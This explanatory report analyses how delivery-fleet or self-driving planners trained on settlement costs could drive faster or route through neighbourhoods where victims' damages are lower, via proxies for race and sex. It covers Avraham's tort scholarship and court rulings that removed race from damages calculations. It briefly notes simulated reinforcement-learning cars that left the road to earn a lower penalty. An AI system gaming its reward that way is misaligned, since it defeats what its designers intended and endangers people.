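# Inferring accident victims' likely damages from neighborhood, vehicle and appearance

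## What an accident costs the party at fault, and how software could learn it

Under tort law, the body of law on wrongful injury, someone who carelessly injures another person in traffic usually owes that person compensation. If the driver was at work, the employer normally owes it too, and in most cases an insurer ends up paying. The payout is the money the party at fault or its insurer pays the victim, through a settlement or court judgment. Payouts for similar injuries vary widely, largely because they cover lost wages, which differ from victim to victim.

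For a company that runs many vehicles, this makes some people cheaper to injure than others. That has long been true, but a human driver rarely knows what a stranger on the crossing earns. Software that chooses speeds and routes may differ if a company fits it to past accident costs, because those costs partly reflect who the victims were. Such software could in principle use the street, the hour, the make of a car or a pedestrian's coat to predict where injuries will cost the company less, and take more risk there, even if nobody entered a person's race, sex or income. Payout-driven risk redistribution, as this report uses the term, is a shift of accident risk toward people whose injuries the operator expects to pay less for.

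### The parts of a payout

Lawyers divide compensation for an injury into economic damages, which cover money losses (mainly medical costs and lost earnings), and non-economic damages, which cover pain, suffering and similar losses. The party at fault also pays for damage to a car or other property. Courts occasionally add punitive damages to punish conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

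Lost earnings depend most directly on who the victim is. If a broken hip keeps a surgeon and a shop assistant off work for six months, the surgeon's wage claim may be several times larger. As the legal scholar Jennifer Wriggins wrote in a 2019 review for the online law journal Jotwell, "it costs less to harm some people than others". She lists poorer schooling, racism, geography and family responsibilities among the reasons some people earn less. For victims with no earnings history, such as children, US courts and experts have used wage tables that differ by race.

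Medical costs depend more on the injury than on the victim, though hospital prices vary by location and a victim with poor health cover may get less treatment and so have smaller bills. Non-economic damages have no market price, so negotiators often estimate them as a rough multiple of the medical bills, and smaller bills tend to reduce them too. Property damages are usually higher for a dented luxury car than for a dented old hatchback because the repairs cost more. Punitive damages depend on the defendant's behaviour, but US courts tend to keep them in some proportion to the rest of the award, so the victim's earnings can still affect them.

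Few of these sums become public because, as Wriggins notes, the parties usually settle informally and in private. The operator and its insurer hold the records, so they are better placed than any outside researcher to learn what injuries cost in different places. They are also the ones who would save money by acting on it.

### Expected liability

Before a trip, an operator can only estimate what accidents will cost it. The estimate is its expected liability:

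*Expected liability = chance of a crash × chance that the crash leads to a successful claim × average payout on such a claim*

The chance of a crash depends on speed, traffic and attention. Whether a claim succeeds depends on evidence of fault and on whether the victim knows a claim is possible, finds a lawyer and can afford to wait. Di, Chen and Talley (2020) explain in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* that a victim's own carelessness can eliminate compensation under contributory negligence, but only reduces it under comparative negligence.

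Suppose a delivery van uses two streets, Elm and Oak, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance per trip of injuring someone on either. On Elm, 60 percent of injuries lead to a successful claim and the average payout is $100,000, so each trip carries an expected liability of 60 cents. On Oak, the figures are 40 percent and $50,000, and the expected liability is 20 cents. Now let faster driving double the chance of a crash on either street and save 30 cents of the driver's time. On Elm, speeding adds 60 cents of liability to save 30, a bad bargain. On Oak it adds only 20. A company that minimises its costs speeds on Oak and not on Elm, and people on Oak suffer twice as many crashes as before. (The numbers are invented. Ronen Avraham and Kimberly Yuracko, whose article Wriggins reviews, make a related argument about where a delivery company would send its vans.)

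Insurers routinely do this multiplication, using a single probability that a driver will crash and a claim will follow. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) calculates each driver's expected claim cost as the probability of a claim times the claim amount. The average predicted probability starts at about 0.043.

Di and colleagues similarly calculate crash loss as probability times severity, both of which fall as the parties take more care. The manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle sets its level of care in advance, which their model represents as sensor quality. Severity in the model depends only on how careful the two parties are. If an operator measures severity by the dollars it pays out, severity also depends on the victim's wages and address, and it becomes worth spending more on care in some places than in others.

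The incentive is most direct where the company that writes the software also pays the victims. According to the Changing Lanes newsletter article *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, the robotaxi company Waymo accepts liability as the legal operator in every market, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber handles fleet logistics.

### Where payouts could enter driving software

The planner is the part of a self-driving or routing system that chooses speeds, manoeuvres or routes. Engineers can write its rules by hand or, in a learned planner, fit them to data. The robotaxi company Motional describes moving from a rule-based planner to a learned one, in which a trained "ranker" weighs quick reaction to nearby traffic against whether a trajectory remains feasible further ahead.

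Such a planner's behavior depends heavily on its training target, the quantity it is trained to predict or reduce. Crashes, injuries and payouts are different targets. A driving system trained on payouts is so far hypothetical, and no publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe one, though an operator could build one without announcing it. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) trains software on claim costs, but to forecast what an insurer will owe, not to drive. *Prescriptive Optimization* is slightly closer, since its method pays human drivers for driving more safely in order to lower the insurer's total loss.

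A payout could most simply enter the software as a penalty in motion planning, which chooses the vehicle's movement for the next few seconds. Many motion planners score candidate paths and choose the one with the lowest penalty. *QuAD* (2024) lists the penalties in one such planner: collision, following too closely, harsh acceleration, straying from the lane centre, leaving the lane, slow progress and speeding. Engineers tuned those penalties by hand, and learned planners were then trained to imitate the hand-tuned planner. A payout penalty in the hand-tuned planner could therefore influence the learned planners even if they never received a dollar figure.

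The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has an adjustable penalty on collision probability, plus a very large fixed penalty once that probability passes a threshold. Multiplying the adjustable penalty by a predicted payout would be a small change to the code. The fixed penalty would limit the harm, because the planner could shift risk from people with high predicted payouts to people with low ones only when choosing among paths below the threshold.

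Software could also learn these costs through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, called the reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports rewards for safety, reaching the goal, comfort and obeying the rules. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of plus 25 for finishing the trip, minus 10 for hitting another vehicle, and minus 15 for leaving the road or for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalty for a collision here already depends on what the car hits, in order to protect people. An operator could replace the 10 and the 15 with local average payouts without changing the training procedure.

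Unequal penalties can lead a simulated car to behave in ways its designers did not want. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) mentions trials in which the car drove off the road to incur a lower penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. The paper notes this only in passing and gives no figures, and the penalties did not depend on who was injured.

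Real payouts would be hard to use as a reward, since crashes are rare and claims can take years to settle. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* addresses the same delay, since its software's accuracy is known only when a claim settles, and suggests using insurers' interim estimates instead. An operator would probably train its planner on predicted payouts, similarly. The predictions would have to be based on what the operator knows about a crash, such as the place, time and vehicles.

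Commercial practice comes closest to this in route choice. Munich Re's *Improve safety and reduce risk with data from Route Scores*, a sponsored interview with a manager at the insurer that FleetOwner ran in 2024, describes a score for the places a truck fleet drives through. The score draws on a database of settlements and average claims by location, along with fatality rates on different types of road. Munich Re uses it to coach fleets on avoiding costly areas, including what the manager calls "hell-hole jurisdictions". Local payout data therefore already influences where trucks go. But the score is only advice to fleet managers, and because it combines payouts with fatality rates, a detour based on it may avoid danger, claimants who would be expensive to compensate, or both.

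The insurer Allstate has patented a more automatic method, though a patent is not evidence that anyone has deployed it. In *Route risk mitigation* (2023), an autonomous vehicle compares two routes and takes the less risky one. Under two of the patent's claims, risk can cover the loss cost of past accidents, including medical cost. An earlier Allstate patent in the same family, with the same title, lets the vehicle choose a route to make insurance cheaper.

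Payouts could also affect which software is used, if a fleet manager chooses between versions by their insurance premiums. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade launched a policy that cuts per-mile rates by about 50 percent for Teslas driving with the Full Self-Driving system, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla's Data* (2026). Electrek adds that the price depends partly on the software version in the car. Lemonade attributes the discount to lower risk, and nothing suggests that it reflects victims with lower damages. But premiums generally reflect the size of claims as well as their number. A manager who always installed the version with the lowest premium could therefore favour one that crashes where claims are small, even if no engineer had trained any version on payouts.

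### What survives when an attribute is deleted

The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected attributes, which are personal characteristics such as race or sex. An obvious safeguard is attribute removal, which deletes the protected attributes from a model's inputs and leaves the other inputs and the training target unchanged. For example, Allstate's 2023 patent lists gender among the driver details that could be used to calculate its risk values. Attribute removal would delete gender and keep location, time of day and make of vehicle. Any of these may be a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about something the system is not given, as a street carries information about income.

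Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose one pedestrian in five belongs to some group, and a system records five facts about each pedestrian, each twice as common inside the group as outside it. One such fact raises the probability of membership from 20 to 33 percent. All five together raise it to about 89 percent, provided each adds information the others don't. Real clues overlap, so the gain is smaller, but a system may record hundreds of them.

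Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described the problem early, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), and called it "redundant encoding". Their example is a long history of online activity, from which sex or sexual orientation can still be inferred after someone deletes the fields that state it. They add that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists, and they cite redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole districts, as a well-known case.

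Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, show the mechanism in a formula. Write *x* for the permitted features, *d* for the protected attribute and μ for the expected claim. With *d* deleted, the best prediction from *x* alone is

$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

which is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely each group is given the permitted features. Take two streets where victims from group A would receive $100,000 on average and victims from group B $60,000. If a quarter of the people on one street belong to B, the prediction there is $90,000. If three quarters of the people on the other belong to B, it is $70,000. The model has no input for group, yet the $20,000 gap comes entirely from group membership.

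### Inferring a group and inferring a payout

The payout doesn't have to depend on the group once the street is known, as it does in that example. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs a case in which the permitted features fully determine how claims are distributed, so the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction even though it is correlated with those features. A payout model could work the same way. If people on a street earn little, settlements there are small, and a model can learn that from the settlements without estimating anyone's race or sex. Where one group lives mostly on such streets, that group still bears most of the extra risk.

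Inferring someone's group membership is therefore different from inferring the payout, though people often confuse the two. A planner could fail every test of its ability to guess race and still drive faster where injuries lead to smaller payouts. And even if a camera system could reliably tell men from women, there would be no financial reason for it to treat them differently unless their payouts or their chances of a successful claim differed.

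The distinction also limits what a statistical repair can do. Lindholm and colleagues propose replacing the street-by-street group shares in the formula with the same shares everywhere, which would give both streets in the example above a prediction of $80,000. But if payouts depend only on the permitted features, the repair changes nothing. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that in this case the corrected price is the same as the price with the attribute left out. Lindholm and colleagues say their definition does not address unequal effects on groups. Income is usually not a protected attribute, so a company could delete every attribute the law protects without removing the differences in pay that lost-earnings claims reflect.

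## A delivery fleet that learns from its settlement costs

The incentive to take more risk where injuries cost less exists without any software. In *Torts and Discrimination*, the legal scholar Ronen Avraham (2015) explains it with two hypothetical managers, one at a school bus company and one at FedEx. Replacing either manager with a model trained on past settlements changes little, but it makes it possible to calculate how much of the incentive remains after deleting race and sex from the data.

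### The school bus and the FedEx truck

The bus company serves private schools, some for boys and some for girls, in white and in Black neighborhoods. It has new and old buses, and good and inexperienced drivers. The manager wants to halve the cost of accidents, and the staff propose sending the best drivers and safest buses to the boys' schools in white neighborhoods, and the worst of each to the girls' schools in Black ones. The plan would save money even if the number of accidents stayed the same, because courts would award less for a Black girl's future earnings than for a white boy's. The manager feels uneasy and asks the company's lawyers, who reply that the plan is acceptable and that rejecting it may breach the manager's duty to the company.

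According to Avraham, FedEx has more than 30,000 vehicles on the road each day, about three accidents a day, and a death or injury every two and a half days. Courts hold its drivers to the same standard of care everywhere, but an accident in a white neighborhood, where incomes are usually higher, would cost the company more. It therefore has a reason to drive more slowly there. This affects the care level, or how cautiously one drives in a place. Slow driving also delays deliveries, so the company has a reason to send trucks through Black neighborhoods instead, where it can drive faster at less expense. This affects the activity level, or how much one drives in a place. The second effect is harder to police because an officer can measure a truck's speed but would rarely have grounds to question its route.

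Payouts don't always rank people in the same order. Avraham calculates what one-year-olds would receive for medical costs of $2,000 a year for life, using government life tables that differ by race and sex. A Black boy would get $11,000 less than a white boy because his life expectancy in the tables is shorter, and a white girl would get $9,600 more than the white boy because hers is longer. An injury that needs lifelong care but doesn't reduce earnings could therefore cost more when the victim is female. A model trained on settlements would learn whichever ranking the company's mix of injuries produced.

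### Evidence that companies do this

Avraham finds little direct evidence that companies calculate this way. He cites a leaked 2005 Walmart memo that proposed adding physical tasks to every job to discourage unhealthy applicants. The memo shows a company avoiding a group of people because of what they cost, but the cost was employee health care. A 1991 World Bank memo by Lawrence Summers, then its chief economist, comes closer in its reasoning. It argues that polluting industry belongs where wages are lowest, because the health costs of pollution depend on lost earnings. However, it concerns the siting of industry in poor countries, not traffic.

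The rest of his evidence is mostly unequal outcomes with several possible causes. A Harvard study found more injuries from negligence in New York hospitals that served more minority patients, and Avraham grants that nobody fully understands why. Polluting sites cluster near poor and minority neighborhoods, but he says evidence of causation is lacking. In one of his more specific cases, a landfill in Dickson County, Tennessee, contaminated the wells of both Black and white families. County commissioners voted to settle with several white families and ignored a Black family. But that decision came after the harm, and a public body made it. He also looked for signs that higher prices for women's shampoo and deodorant reflected liability costs, and found no direct evidence.

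None of these examples involves a vehicle. He concludes that perverse incentives exist "at least to some level", a much weaker claim than that companies act on them.

Later articles make the same argument about incentives. Avraham and Yuracko (2017), in *Torts and Discrimination*, the published version of the draft, trace the incentive to wage, life-expectancy and working-life tables that differ by race and sex. Yuracko and Avraham (2018), in *Valuing black lives*, write that race-based tables encourage companies to place more risk on minority communities, and Dominioni likewise describes an incentive to target underprivileged groups. *The Color of Pain* goes further, predicting that people will generally be more careful around white people because they know that harming them costs more on average. That seems doubtful for ordinary drivers, few of whom have ever seen a table of damages, but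 more plausible for a company with thousands of claims on file.

Insurance weakens the incentive for some fleets. Avraham points out that car insurers raise a driver's premium after an accident regardless of the victim's sex or race. A small company that buys full insurance may therefore gain little from injuring one person instead of another. A company that pays its own claims keeps all the savings from lower damages, and one whose premiums depend on the size of its past claims keeps some of them.

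### Training a model on the settlements

Suppose a fleet leaves these decisions to software. For each of the company's past accidents, its engineers record *x*, the facts available beforehand (such as street, hour and type of vehicle), and *D*, the amount the company eventually paid. They fit a model *f(x)* that predicts *D* from *x*.

Many such models learn by minimising squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome. For accidents with the same *x*, that average splits into two parts:

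$$E[(D-f(x))^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(D \mid x) + \big(f(x)-E[D \mid x]\big)^2$$

The first part is the spread of payouts among accidents with identical recorded features, which no choice of *f* can reduce. The second part is zero when *f(x)* equals *E[D|x]*, the average payout for accidents with those features. The best predictor is therefore that average, and a flexible model with enough data will come close to it.

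Suppose the engineers delete the victim's group, *g*, from the model. As in Lindholm and colleagues' formula for insurance prices, *E[D|x]* becomes an average of the groups' expected payouts *E[D|g,x]*, weighted by the group shares *P(g|x)*. Those shares enter through the accident records, which reflect who was on which street when a van hit someone, so nobody has to program them. The manager in the school bus story had to approve a plan that named the groups, but an engineer who fits this model might never see such a plan, and so might never think to call the legal department.

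### Two neighborhoods

An invented example shows how much information about the group survives. Suppose the average payout for a death is $3.0 million in one group and $1.8 million in another, a gap of $1.2 million. In North, 80 percent of the people on the street belong to the higher-payout group. In South, 20 percent do. The fleet has deleted the group and kept the location, so its model predicts

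- North: 0.8 × $3.0m + 0.2 × $1.8m = $2.76m
- South: 0.2 × $3.0m + 0.8 × $1.8m = $2.04m

The difference is $0.72 million, or 60 percent of the original gap. That percentage equals the difference between the two neighborhoods' group shares, 80 minus 20. As long as payouts depend only on the group, the fraction of the gap that remains equals the difference in group probability between the two situations. Deleting the attribute removes the incentive completely only if the remaining features carry no information about that attribute.

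Suppose a camera could also detect a style of coat, for example, that 70 percent of the lower-payout group and 30 percent of the other group wear in both neighborhoods. Of 100 people in South, 80 belong to the lower-payout group. Of those 80, 56 wear the coat, as do 6 of the other 20. A person in South wearing the coat therefore has a 56 in 62 chance, about 90 percent, of belonging to the lower-payout group. The same arithmetic gives about 10 percent for a person in North without the coat.

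| Location and coat | Chance of belonging to the lower-payout group | Predicted payout |
|---|---|---|
| North, no coat | 10% | $2.88m |
| North, coat | 37% | $2.56m |
| South, no coat | 63% | $2.24m |
| South, coat | 90% | $1.92m |

About 81 percent of the original gap remains between the top and bottom rows. The coat has no effect on anyone's damages in this example, yet wearing it lowers the predicted payout by about $320,000 in either neighborhood. The prediction is also wrong for many individuals. Someone from the higher-payout group who walks through South in the coat would bring a $3.0 million claim, but the model predicts $1.92 million. A planner using that figure would take less care around them.

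### What the fleet does with the prediction

A planner has to turn the predicted payout into a speed. Let *v* be the speed and *k* the cost of running a van for an hour, so that driving one kilometre costs *k/v* in time. Let the chance of killing someone on that kilometre be λ*v*⁴, and assume that every death leads to a successful claim. The fleet then minimises

$$\frac{k}{v} + \lambda D v^4$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest speed:

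$$v^* = \left(\frac{k}{4\lambda D}\right)^{1/5}$$

A lower *D* means a higher speed, though the fifth root reduces the effect. Using location alone, the fleet drives about 6 percent faster in South than in North. Because risk grows with the fourth power of speed, each kilometre in South carries about 27 percent more risk of a death.

| What the fleet uses to predict payouts | North and South payouts compared | Extra speed in South | Extra fatal risk per kilometre |
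|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's group | $3.0m and $1.8m | 11% | 50% |
| Location and coat | $2.88m and $1.92m | 9% | 39% |
| Location alone | $2.76m and $2.04m | 6% | 27% |
| Location, plus $5m for any death | $7.76m and $7.04m | 2% | 8% |

(The first row compares a member of the higher-payout group in North with a member of the other group in South. The second compares people without the coat in North with people wearing it in South.)

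The fourth power is a rule of thumb from road safety research, usually credited to the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson. His "power model" relates fatal crashes to the average speed of traffic on a road. The exponent tends to be lower on city streets than on rural roads, and a single van's risk may not follow the same curve as average traffic. But the difference in risk depends only weakly on the exponent. With an exponent *n*, the ratio of the risks is the ratio of the payouts raised to the power *n*/(*n*+1). The extra risk in South is 22 percent if *n* is 2 and 25 percent if it is 3, and it always stays below the 35 percent difference in payouts.

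Risk differs less between the groups than between the streets, because members of both groups walk in both neighborhoods. Higher-payout people in South, for example, are also exposed to the faster vans. If the neighborhoods have equal populations and traffic, members of the lower-payout group face about 16 percent more risk on average than members of the higher-payout group.

The last row of the table adds a cost of $5 million to every death, whoever the victim is, which could represent bad publicity, an official investigation or a suspended licence. Avraham says that bad publicity, boycotts and social norms might prevent targeting. In this model, the added cost reduces the extra risk from 27 percent to 8 percent but doesn't eliminate it. A speed limit could also help, because a fleet that obeys it would drive at the same speed in both neighborhoods if both of its preferred speeds were above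 the limit.

Neither of these fixes the choice of route. At the fleet's preferred speeds, its total cost per kilometre is about 6 percent lower in South, so it will route a van bound for elsewhere through South even if that makes the trip up to 6 percent longer. At that limit, the expected payout is the same as on the route through North, but the chance of killing someone is 35 percent higher. If the two routes are equally long, every van goes through South, even with the extra $5 million, because South is still slightly cheaper. Small differences in payouts can therefore move a lot of traffic, and the preference for South disappears only if the fleet assigns a death the same cost in both places.

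### What a driver can know in advance

The calculation so far assumes that the fleet can predict payouts before it chooses a speed. *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (Kaplow and Shavell 1996) explains why this matters. When courts measure each victim's loss accurately, people who might cause accidents take precautions that better match the harm they are likely to do, but only to the extent that they know about that harm when they choose their precautions. If they don't, accuracy cannot change their behavior and has no social value. The working-paper version adds that litigants generally gain from spending money to prove damages whether or not society benefits.

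Most human drivers are close to the uninformed case. Avraham's example is someone driving in an unfamiliar place, with no idea who might step into the road. Such a driver would behave the same way if courts awarded every victim average damages. *Information and the aim of adjudication* describes the opposite extreme, in which people foresee the exact harm at no cost. Accurate awards then lead them to adjust their behavior to the circumstances, although the article notes that perfect foresight may never exist.

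Training a model on settlements moves a fleet from the first case toward the second. The fleet can observe street, hour and clothing before an accident, and they are useful to it only to the extent that they predict what it would pay afterwards. The lawyers' work on each claim supplies the training data. Evidence about a victim's salary reaches the company too late to affect that accident, but it can affect how carefully the company drives on the same street the next year.

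The two-neighborhood example can be used to calculate the value of that foresight. Suppose the fleet drives equally far in North and South and at first knows only the citywide average payout, $2.4 million, so it drives at one speed everywhere. Once it learns the average for each neighborhood, it slows down in North, where the risk of a death falls by 11 percent, and speeds up in South, where the risk rises by 14 percent. The fleet's total spending on time and payouts falls by about 0.2 percent, and total deaths rise by about 1.7 percent.

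Many managers would not think a saving as small as 0.2 percent worth the trouble or the embarrassment, but software that minimises cost makes the change without anyone weighing either. Kaplow and Shavell also find that accurate damages encourage uninformed people to learn about risks before they act. That is usually good, for instance if a company learns which junctions are dangerous, but the same incentive would reward a fleet for finding out where people with small claims live.

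### The case for letting care follow payouts

Some economists would defend the fleet, and Avraham sets out their argument at length before answering it. They hold that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Since precautions take money and time, they should go where they prevent the most harm. People already accept this principle when drivers slow down near a playground. If an injury to one person causes a larger loss than the same injury to another, they argue, spending the same to protect both wastes money that could have prevented more loss elsewhere.

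His illustration uses a white boy and a Black girl from otherwise identical families. Losing a leg would cost either child $1 million in medical bills, pain and similar losses. It would also cost the boy $1 million in future income, but the girl only $500,000. A better driver would lower each child's risk of the injury from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which is worth $2,000 to the boy (0.1 percent of $2 million) and $1,500 to the girl. If the better driver costs $1,800, the boy's family should pay for one and the girl's should not. Suppose the company were forced to hire the better driver for her anyway. She would be $100 better off with the ordinary driver and $1,600 in cash, and whoever paid for the better driver would save $200.

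According to this argument, a court that requires equal safety overrides the girl's own interests in the name of helping her. If society thinks her future income is unfairly low, it can give her money. Kaplow and Shavell argued in earlier work that taxes and transfers could replace any redistribution through accident law and leave everyone better off. On this view, it also doesn't matter that the wage tables reflect past injustice, because the lost income is real whatever caused it. And since the government publishes the tables for free, using them seems to improve accuracy at no cost.

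Avraham accepts that a victim's savings shouldn't determine whether a driver protects them, since savings pass to heirs, but does not extend this to the ability to earn, which is lost at death. Someone else would have had Mark Zuckerberg's fortune if he had died at 70, but nobody would have created it if he had died at 18. A defender of efficiency can therefore argue that society, as well as the family, loses a high earner's future work.

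The argument relies largely on the $1,600, which a pedestrian in South doesn't receive. She has no contract with the fleet, and the fleet keeps the money it saves by driving faster unless a government taxes and redistributes it. Economists may reply that she will receive damages if a van hits her. Damages compensate reasonably well for a broken wrist, but they can't compensate her if she dies.

The argument also assumes that the payout measures the loss. Robert Cooter's *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* gives a reason to doubt this for deaths. The Hand rule, which comes from the American judge Learned Hand, requires a precaution if it costs less than the accident losses it is expected to prevent. We can also use the rule to infer the size of a loss from the precautions the law requires. If the law requires people to spend $1,800 to remove a 0.1 percent chance of a death, it treats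 the death as a loss of at least $1.8 million. Cooter reports that damages calculated this way would be several times the US average award in fatal car accidents.

If he's right, a fleet that minimises payouts drives too fast everywhere, even by the standard of efficiency. The efficient difference in risk between North and South depends on the part of the loss that payouts leave out. If that part is the same for everyone, the difference is closer to the 8 percent in the table than to the 27 percent, but if it grows in proportion to earnings, the difference stays at 27 percent. The efficiency argument therefore doesn't justify everything a payout-minimising planner does, although it would still allow some difference in risk whenever total losses differ.

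### Avraham's replies

Avraham wants to show that targeting is inefficient as well as unfair, and he admits that this is very hard. He begins with the tables, which he considers too crude to measure an individual's loss. A 39-year-old man has about 36 years left on average, but the standard deviation is 14 years, so about a third of such men live fewer than 22 more years or more than 50. The tables also describe the present, while an injured child would have earned most of their income decades from now. Women's education and employment have changed a great deal, and a table based on earlier generations would understate what a girl injured today could have earned.

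This is a good objection to the way courts calculate damages, but a weak one against the fleet. The fleet's model predicts what courts and insurers will pay, and it can do that accurately even if the payments rest on bad estimates. If a table undervalues girls, the model will reproduce the undervaluation. The objection does undermine the claim that the fleet's savings are also savings to society, since the fleet may be basing its decisions on those bad estimates.

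He also argues that wage gaps result partly from inefficient discrimination. If employers expect women to leave, they invest less in training them, and some women then leave because their prospects are poor. Their low earnings confirm the employers' belief but don't measure what the women could have produced. On this argument, courts should award what people would have earned in a fair market. Avraham acknowledges that few parents would change a child's education because of how courts treat rare accidents. He answers that workers from these groups might avoid dangerous jobs if they knew that employers had less reason to protect them. That would be a real harm, but he doesn't estimate its size, and it has little to do with pedestrians.

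His most persuasive reply is that people care about equality as well as income, and economists normally include whatever people care about when they measure welfare. If a society regards the death of a low earner as just as bad as the death of a high earner, the lower payout no longer measures the harm. The fleet that speeds up in South then saves money for itself and moves the harm to other people. In the example above, the 1.7 percent increase in deaths counts as a plain loss. Society would then be better off if companies never learned where victims' damages are lower.

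Avraham acknowledges that nobody has established how much efficiency people would give up for equality, and that in some societies many people's preferences are racist or sexist. An economist can also answer that taxes would achieve equality at lower cost. Avraham replies that real tax systems fail too. He compares the ideal tax system to a spacecraft that travels near the speed of light, which is possible in theory but no reason to stop building slower ones that work. The comparison is fair up to a point, because a pedestrian in South bears the extra risk now, whether or not a legislature ever compensates her for it.

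Finally, he appeals to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that lead to the best results overall, even when breaking one would give a better result in a particular case. He imagines a driver whose brakes fail and must hit either a white male or a Black female. A company could train its drivers to hit the one with the lower damages. A rule utilitarian would have the driver choose at random, because the harm to social cohesion from always sacrificing the same group could outweigh the savings. Avraham says supporters of this view would still have to show the long-run benefit. The reply seems better suited to software than to people, since a company chooses a planner's rule in advance and applies it to every trip.

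Avraham proposes that courts use one wage table, one life table and one working-life table for everyone, regardless of race or sex. He considers a compromise in which the company pays the resulting award and recovers the difference through a tax credit, but rejects it because some victims would still be cheaper for the company after the credit. For a fleet, even the full remedy would leave part of the incentive in place. He intends the average wage for children and others without an established earnings record. An adult with a job would still claim her own lost wages, and a model trained on those settlements would still predict smaller payouts on streets where people earn less.

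## Courts that took race out of damages calculations

In the two-neighborhood example, the fleet deleted the victim's group from its records but kept learning from payouts that depended on it. A court or legislature can remove race from the payouts themselves. If courts stop awarding less for a Black child than for a white one, a model trained on settlements will learn a smaller difference. A federal judge in New York took race out of damages calculations in two rulings, and California did so by statute. A Mississippi court refused to use a neighborhood average.

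### How a table lowers a child's award

A working adult can prove lost earnings with payslips, but a child has none, so economists use averages from three kinds of table. A wage table gives a year's pay, a work-life table shows how many years a person can expect to work, and a life-expectancy table shows how many years of medical care an injured person will need. Many of these tables have separate entries for men and women, and some for Black and white people. For a child who has died, the economist multiplies yearly earnings by years of work, discounts the total to its value today, and subtracts what the child would have spent on living expenses.

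One traffic case shows the effect of sex on damages calculations. In January 1995, Cheryl May ran a stop sign in rural Mississippi and collided with a Greyhound bus. The crash killed her and her three children. The state supreme court's opinion in *Greyhound Lines, Inc. v. Gerald Sutton* (Mills, 2000) gives the calculations of each side's economist.

| Child | Age | Families' economist | Greyhound's economist |
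|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 8 | $613,436 | $1,753.04 |
| Sumone | 3 | $334,074 | $520.30 |
| Nicholas | 1 | $589,697 | $1,602.67 |

The families' economist started from the average earnings of a high school graduate and took 30 percent off for living expenses. Marcus's figure is slightly higher than Nicholas's because Marcus would have started work sooner. Sumone's age was between her brothers', so age alone would have put her figure between theirs. Her figure is at least 43 percent lower than either because the families' economist assumed that a girl would earn less and work for fewer years. Greyhound's economist used the mother's income of about $8,000 a year and assumed the children would have spent 94 percent of their earnings on themselves.

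Race-based tables can lower a Black victim's damages. In an example from PropertyCasualty360's *It's Hard to Have a Discussion About This* (2022), a manager's lost earnings come to $2,069,865 if he is white and $1,666,297 if he is Black, because the tables list shorter life expectancies and fewer working years for Black men. Wage tables can produce an even larger gap. Dominioni's *Biased Damages Awards* multiplies average 2015 incomes by 35 years of work for every child. This gives a two-year-old white boy about $2.12 million, a Black boy $1.36 million, a white girl $1.27 million and a Black girl $1.07 million.

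### McMillan and the ferry crash

In 2003 a Staten Island ferry that New York City had operated negligently crashed and left a passenger, James McMillan, quadriplegic. At trial, the city relied on statistics suggesting that a Black man with his injury would die sooner than other people with the same injury, which would have meant fewer years of care to pay for.

In *McMillan v. City of New York*, Judge Weinstein (2008) refused to use racial statistics to estimate life expectancy. He considered racial categories too unreliable because government definitions had changed repeatedly and many Americans have mixed ancestry. He also found that income and living conditions explained much of the difference in life expectancy. He held that a court that relies on racial statistics is discriminating on behalf of the state, which violates the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process.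 He instead used predictions for men of all races, particularly men with quadriplegia, so his estimate still took sex into account. An advisory jury recommended $18.3 million, according to FindLaw's *Judge Jack Weinstein's Ruling Barring the Use of Race*.

Weinstein criticised race-based tables for ignoring education, place of residence and employment. He cited a study in which Black residents of well-off parts of New York City lived as long as white Americans nationwide, and another in which ZIP-code incomes and health risks largely explained why more Black men than white men died of heart disease. These are good reasons to think race is a crude predictor, but they also suggest that an address might be a better one, which is awkward for anyone worried about proxies. Weinstein didn't use McMillan's address to shorten his predicted life, but an insurer forecasting payouts would have good reason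 to use it.

Mallery, who wrote about the case for the Minnesota State Bar Association as a law student, says McMillan's lawyer asked the city's expert how he knew that McMillan was Black. The expert had no acceptable answer. A lawyer would gain little by asking the same question about a payout model that has no field for race.

Other judges had already rejected race-based earnings figures. Weinstein cites a 1991 case in which the government wanted to use Black men's wages to value the claim of a plaintiff with a white mother and a Black father. The court used the average earnings of all persons instead. In 2004 a Utah court told an expert to redo a calculation that had reduced a victim's lost income because the victim was Native American. Courts had once used racial statistics openly. In 1905, after a steamship collision, a federal court cut the awards for Black victims by ten percent more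 on average than those for white victims, and cut three of them by 40 percent or more.

*McMillan* is a weaker precedent than its language suggests. A trial judge decided it, so other courts don't have to follow it, and the city didn't defend the statistics when it had the chance. Mallery thinks a higher court is unlikely to settle the question, because a defendant rich enough to appeal would not want to be seen arguing for lower damages based on race.

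### The lead-paint case

Seven years later Weinstein applied the same rule to a child's future earnings. A boy identified as G.M.M. had absorbed lead dust in a Brooklyn apartment and was not yet four at trial. His damages depended largely on how far he would have gone in school without the injury. Weinstein (2015) recounts in *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* that the landlord's lawyer pointed out that only 7.37 percent of Hispanic men in one set of tables had earned a master's degree. The boy's mother had a master's degree, and his father had a bachelor's.

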